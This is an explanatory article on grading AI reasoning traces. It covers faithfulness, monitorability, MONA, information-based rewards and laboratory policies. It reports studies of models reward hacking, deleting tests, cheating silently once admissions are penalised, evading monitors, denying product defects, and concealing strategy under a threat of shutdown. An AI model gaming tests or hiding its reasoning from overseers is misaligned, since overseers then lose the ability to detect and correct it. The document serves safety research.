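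Judges given different evidence should share fewer mistakes. In *BoT-GRPO*'s test on web page code, one judge receives only the user's request and a picture of the finished page, so a reassuring comment in the code can't affect its score. Reasoning traces offer fewer ways to give judges different evidence, but a developer could give one judge the trace and separately test whether the method in the trace works on a changed version of the problem. Checking the judge's criticisms, as *DeepSeekMath-V2* does, offers little protection against reward hacking, because reward hacking relies on faults the judge missed.

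A held-out judge also loses its independence if developers act on its scores too often. For example, if they save twenty versions of a model and release the one the judge scores highest, they have begun to optimise against that judge as well, and its score for the released model will tend to be too high.

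## What happens to written reasoning when it is graded

Calculations inside the network produce both the answer and the reasoning trace that a judge reads, but the trace may not describe how the model reached the answer. Suppose a model gets 16 in the circle puzzle by doubling, then writes out the derivation with chords and crossings because its training rewarded derivations. The derivation is sound and the answer is right, so the model gets a full process reward. Anyone who took the trace as a record of how the model works would expect it to solve the puzzle for six points too, and could be wrong.

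Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability, a weaker requirement, is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behaviour by reading its trace. A trace may leave out most of the calculation and still show that a coding agent plans to delete a failing test. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading traces can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone. A process reward that damaged monitorability could therefore make the reasoning look better while making the model harder to supervise.

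### How faithful traces are

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models chose (A) more often on the new questions, but they gave other reasons for their choice and almost never mentioned the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

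In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning traces short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The results varied greatly by task, and on most tasks larger models depended less on what they had written. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint in its trace only about a quarter of the time.

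Measurements on newer models still find many traces with no passage that clearly affects the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each step matters to the answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues follow its approach in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), sampling continuations from longer and longer parts of a trace. They count a passage as consequential if adding it shifts the chance of the trace's final answer by at least ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. Such a passage appeared in 41.9% of traces from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on difficult science questions, and in 15.0% of traces from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on ethical judgments. The other traces may still have affected the answer, since many small shifts can add up without any one reaching the threshold.

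*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also reports that the text alone gives a reasonable indication of which steps mattered when the answer was wrong, but hardly any when it was right. This is discouraging for judges because right answers are where a process reward is supposed to add something to an outcome reward.

### Training on traces that make no sense

In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. They trained some models on correct reasoning traces and others on traces that had nothing to do with the problem. Each example with a correct trace contained a maze, a trace of the steps that a standard search algorithm called A* takes to solve it, and the resulting path. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check every trace the models wrote. Models trained on correct traces often gave a correct path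 after an invalid trace.

The researchers then paired each maze with a trace from a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched examples found paths about as well as before, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. So if the traces helped the models find paths, it wasn't through the search they appeared to describe.

This shows that accurate answers don't prove a trace means what it seems to mean, but it is much weaker evidence that large models' traces are meaningless. The maze models learned a formal notation by imitation and knew no other language, so a line of the trace had only the meaning training gave it. A large model has learned ordinary language first, so a statement like "each new point doubles the count" will affect what it writes next. If a model can't solve a problem without writing anything, the text must help in some way. When Lanham and colleagues replaced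 the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, their model was no more accurate than when it answered directly, so in that case the words mattered, not just the extra room to compute.

### The safety case for supervising process

Ought, a research organisation that built tools for reasoning with language models, made an influential argument for process supervision in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022). A system trained on outcomes has an incentive to make the measured outcome look good by any means. The danger grows as systems become more capable and as people give them tasks whose results are slow or hard to measure, such as policy advice or long-range forecasts. If people instead build a system from steps they understand, and supervise whether each step is sensible, the system gains less by gaming the final result. Process supervision would also make such systems useful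 for questions with no outcome to train on.

The argument depends on the supervised steps producing the answer. The designs Ought had in mind divide a task into smaller tasks for separate model calls. Each call receives the written results of earlier ones, so information has to pass between calls as text that people can read. A single model writing one long trace can instead carry information forward in its internal state while writing something else. Grading its sentences as if they were Ought's steps assumes that they faithfully reflect its reasoning, which the experiments above call into question.

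Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, avoid this assumption by rewarding actions. Their method is called MONA, for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows from it, while MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment of how promising the action looks:

ordinary credit for action t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

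MONA credit for action t = r_t + approval_t

Here r_t is the immediate reward. The overseer may think as far ahead as they like when scoring an action, but what actually happens later doesn't change the score. If the coding agent deletes the one test its program fails, ordinary training rewards the deletion when the remaining tests pass. Under MONA, the only reward the deletion can earn is the overseer's approval, which a careful overseer won't give.

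In one of the MONA experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests that its code would pass. MONA prevented this, even when the overseer didn't understand the trick, because the reward for writing the tests didn't depend on whether the code later passed them. But MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. It also limits the model to plans whose value the overseer can recognise. DeepSeek had a similar concern, that human ideas of good reasoning could limit a model.

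So the safety case for supervising process doesn't require grading private reasoning. An overseer can approve or reject a system's actions or the finished argument it submits, and keep the ungraded reasoning trace as evidence.

### Penalising what a model admits

Suppose a model attempts a programming problem that it can't solve honestly. Of sixteen attempts, eight use a shortcut to pass the tests and mention it in the trace, four use the shortcut silently, and four are honest failures. A developer gives 1 for passing and subtracts 1 if the trace mentions a shortcut. The silent shortcuts earn 1 and everything else earns 0, so the advantages are

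silent shortcut: +1.73

open shortcut: −0.58

honest failure: −0.58

The developer meant to discourage cheating, but training reinforces the four attempts that cheated without saying so. If the model could sometimes solve the problem honestly, training would reinforce those honest solutions too, but no more than it reinforces the undisclosed cheating.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that when they penalised a model for stating an intention to cheat, the statements could disappear from its reasoning traces while the cheating continued. The overseer then lost the best available warning, with little reduction in cheating.

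Google saw the same effect after accidentally applying a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run, as described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026). During training, the frequency of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61%, while the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

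The hacking itself did not decline, and features of solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common. If the hacks grew at the same rate, hacks not mentioned in the trace became about four times as frequent (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1), while those that were mentioned fell by only about 10%. The much larger fall in suspicious words suggests that many of the remaining mentions became briefer or vaguer. An overseer who searched for those words would have seen what looked like a big improvement.

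This was a small run that contributed to no production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. But in a similar run, after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That makes the penalty a much more likely cause than some general effect of training.

### Whether rewarding clarity or validity does the same harm

Most of the process rewards in earlier sections are given for sound steps, good organisation or attention to evidence, and don't punish admissions. Whether they do similar harm depends on whether the model can earn them more easily by fixing its reasoning or by changing what it writes about that reasoning.

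A model can hide an intention to cheat just by leaving out a sentence, but faking a valid proof is much harder. A model that guesses 16 and then produces a complete derivation has still proved that the answer is 16, just as a mathematician may guess a theorem long before proving it. The trace is unfaithful because it doesn't show how the model first reached the answer. This matters to someone who reads the trace to predict what the model will do elsewhere, but not to someone who only needs a reliable answer.

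Outside mathematics, it is easier for reasoning to look valid when it isn't. In Ren and colleagues' thallium problem, a judge that rewards ruling out alternatives might teach the model to calculate the percentages for the salts it never checked, or it might teach the model to add "no other common thallium salt matches" without calculating anything. Adding the unsupported claim would be worse than the original trace, in which a reader could see that the check was missing. Tiwari and colleagues traced gains in process scores to style, which suggests that models do take such shortcuts.

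Rewards for clarity raise a different problem, because real thinking is often untidy. In training R1, DeepSeek used a simple measure of clarity, rewarding the share of words in the trace that belonged to the intended language. This made the traces easier to read but slightly reduced performance, and a model has no obvious way to exploit it by hiding bad conduct. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a more ambitious definition, which covers length, repetition, backtracking and whether a weaker model can continue from part of the trace, much as the receiver does in RLTR. These measures are reasonable, since wordy traces make oversight harder for weak models. But rewarding a low backtracking count would favour a model that changes its mind without showing the change in its trace.

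Even a penalty on length can remove information that an overseer needs. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty that applied only when all the answers in a group were correct. They had another model rate each reasoning trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. After 200 training steps, the combined score on the science questions had fallen modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48, even though the training did not penalise the model for revealing anything.

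So the harm can extend to rewards for clarity and validity, though there is much less direct evidence of this than of harm from penalties on content. Researchers could measure it by repeating Google's count with a validity reward. They would identify shortcuts from the solutions themselves, for example with hidden tests or changed problems, and track what share of them are described in the trace. The reward would have improved the reasoning if shortcuts became rarer and that share stayed the same, but only the write-up if the judge's scores rose while the share fell.

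Leaving traces ungraded doesn't fully protect them either. Anwar and colleagues cite work by Hadida and colleagues (2026) in which training on outputs alone led models to obscure their reasoning, even on unseen tasks. In another experiment they cite, by Haskins and colleagues (2026), a model whose traces were never subject to reward learned to conceal its strategy after training on documents that described a monitor and the threat of shutdown.

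### Rewarding traces that predict the output

If ordinary training can wear monitorability down, perhaps a developer could train it back up. Anwar and colleagues reward a trace for being informative about the model's own output. The reward needs no judge and no labels of good or bad behaviour. For each question x, the model writes n traces z and outputs o, and the reward for attempt i is

reward = (1 / length of o_i) × [log P(o_i | x, z_i) − log (average over k of P(o_i | x, z_k))]

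The reward compares the probability the model assigns to an output after that output's own trace with the average probability it assigns to the same output across all the traces for that question. If the trace makes no difference to the output, the reward is 0.

On the six-point question, half the attempts derive 31 and half double to 32. Suppose each answer is a single token and each trace makes its own answer certain. The average probability of either answer across traces is then 0.5, so every attempt earns log(1/0.5) = 0.69, including the wrong ones. On the five-point question, every trace leads to 16, so every attempt earns 0. The reward therefore favors traces that show which answer is coming, whether or not the reasoning is good, so it can complement a reward for soundness but can't replace one.

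A model could raise this reward with a private code. It might write "let me think" before answering 31 and "let me see" before answering 32, which would be perfectly informative to the model but useless to a reader. To discourage this, the method limits how far the model's outputs after a given trace can differ from the original model's. The original model would answer much the same after either phrase, so giving the phrases separate meanings uses up the allowed difference. The method also caps the rewards for the most informative traces so that training concentrates on the others.

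The most revealing experiment began with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Anwar and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor. Cheating meant passing the tests the model was shown but failing hidden ones.

| Training | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass hidden tests | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the evasive model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
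| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for longer traces | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Without the limit on outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. Most of the improvement came from less cheating, since the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the cheating that remained. Longer traces alone don't explain the improvement, because a model rewarded for length wrote traces just as long and was still almost as hard to monitor as before.

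The reward reduced cheating even though it did not measure honesty. To find out why, Anwar and colleagues combined traces from one version of the model with code written by the other. The gain came mainly from the traces, because the evasive model could already write correct code when it received a trace describing a correct solution. Training made such traces more common. This result is also evidence against generalizing too broadly from the maze experiment, since here the content of the trace largely determined what the model did.

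In another test, a customer-support model had learned to deny product defects and obscure its reasons. The training reduced its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant cases and raised the share of denials that the monitor detected from 39.5% to 93.1%. The method also helped models that had not been deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, it improved a monitor's ability to predict whether a response would be safe, raising balanced accuracy from 63.8% to 74.6% on one set and by about five points on the other two. The reasoning traces also became shorter.

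The evidence on faithfulness is more mixed. In the programming and customer-support tests, traces influenced the outputs more after training and agreed with them more often. On the harmful requests, the measured influence did not increase. The share of traces with a consequential passage rose in every setting, but only by a few points in most, and the margins of error overlap. For the model damaged by the length penalty, the method recovered 56% of the lost score on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, but rewarding length alone did about as well.

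An earlier paper from the group, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), explains why a more informative trace may still not help a particular monitor. For a behaviour that the output determines, such as whether a program cheats,

information about the output = information about the behaviour + other information about the output

Training might increase only the last term. For example, a trace could reveal the variable names a program will use but not that it hard-codes the test results. The experiments suggest that monitors usually benefit, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

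Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether the gains survive further training or a model that actively tries to evade monitoring. They also tested only single responses, and scoring alternative continuations requires a lot of compute for agents that take many steps. A reasoning trace could pass all their tests and still be hard for a person to follow, because the reward depends on how well the model itself can use the text.

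### What the laboratories do

OpenAI has the broadest stated policy. Its March 2026 paper, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, refers to an ongoing commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models. Read literally, this rules out rewarding clear or valid traces as well as penalising bad ones. It would also rule out Anwar and colleagues' method, which acts directly on the words of the trace, although they present it as an addition to such policies. Google makes a narrower statement. It says that it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and gives the accidental run as an example of why, but leaves open whether it would reward clarity. Anwar and colleagues cite the November 2025 documentation of Claude Opus 4.5 as evidence that Anthropic also avoids direct pressure on the content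 and style of traces.

These policies still allow developers to grade final answers and finished arguments, which can include entire proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a verifier scores the proof that the prover submits. Many of the other methods described earlier, including rubric scores for whole traces and most step scores, would break OpenAI's rule if the company used them on a frontier model.

The policies address only one threat. In March, OpenAI tested whether thirteen models could follow instructions about their traces, such as avoiding certain words. No frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time, which suggested that models would also find it hard to disguise their reasoning. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before the test existed, has very strong control over its traces. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*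 (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase such control. In March, the company had reported that reinforcement learning reduced this control more than tenfold in a small open model, so the effect evidently depends on the training.

The November work also found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve what models can do without writing any reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be an early case. In September, Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers think the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race into unmonitorability. He also co-wrote the position paper *Chain of Thought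 Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which called the opportunity to read traces fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. According to Constantin, the European Union's code of practice turns the paper's request for reporting on monitorability into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

By December, OpenAI and Anthropic were both discussing how to move beyond monitoring traces, according to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026). If models come to do most of their reasoning internally, leaving traces ungraded will offer less and less protection. A process reward would also lose much of its purpose, because the model would no longer reach its answer in the text being graded.
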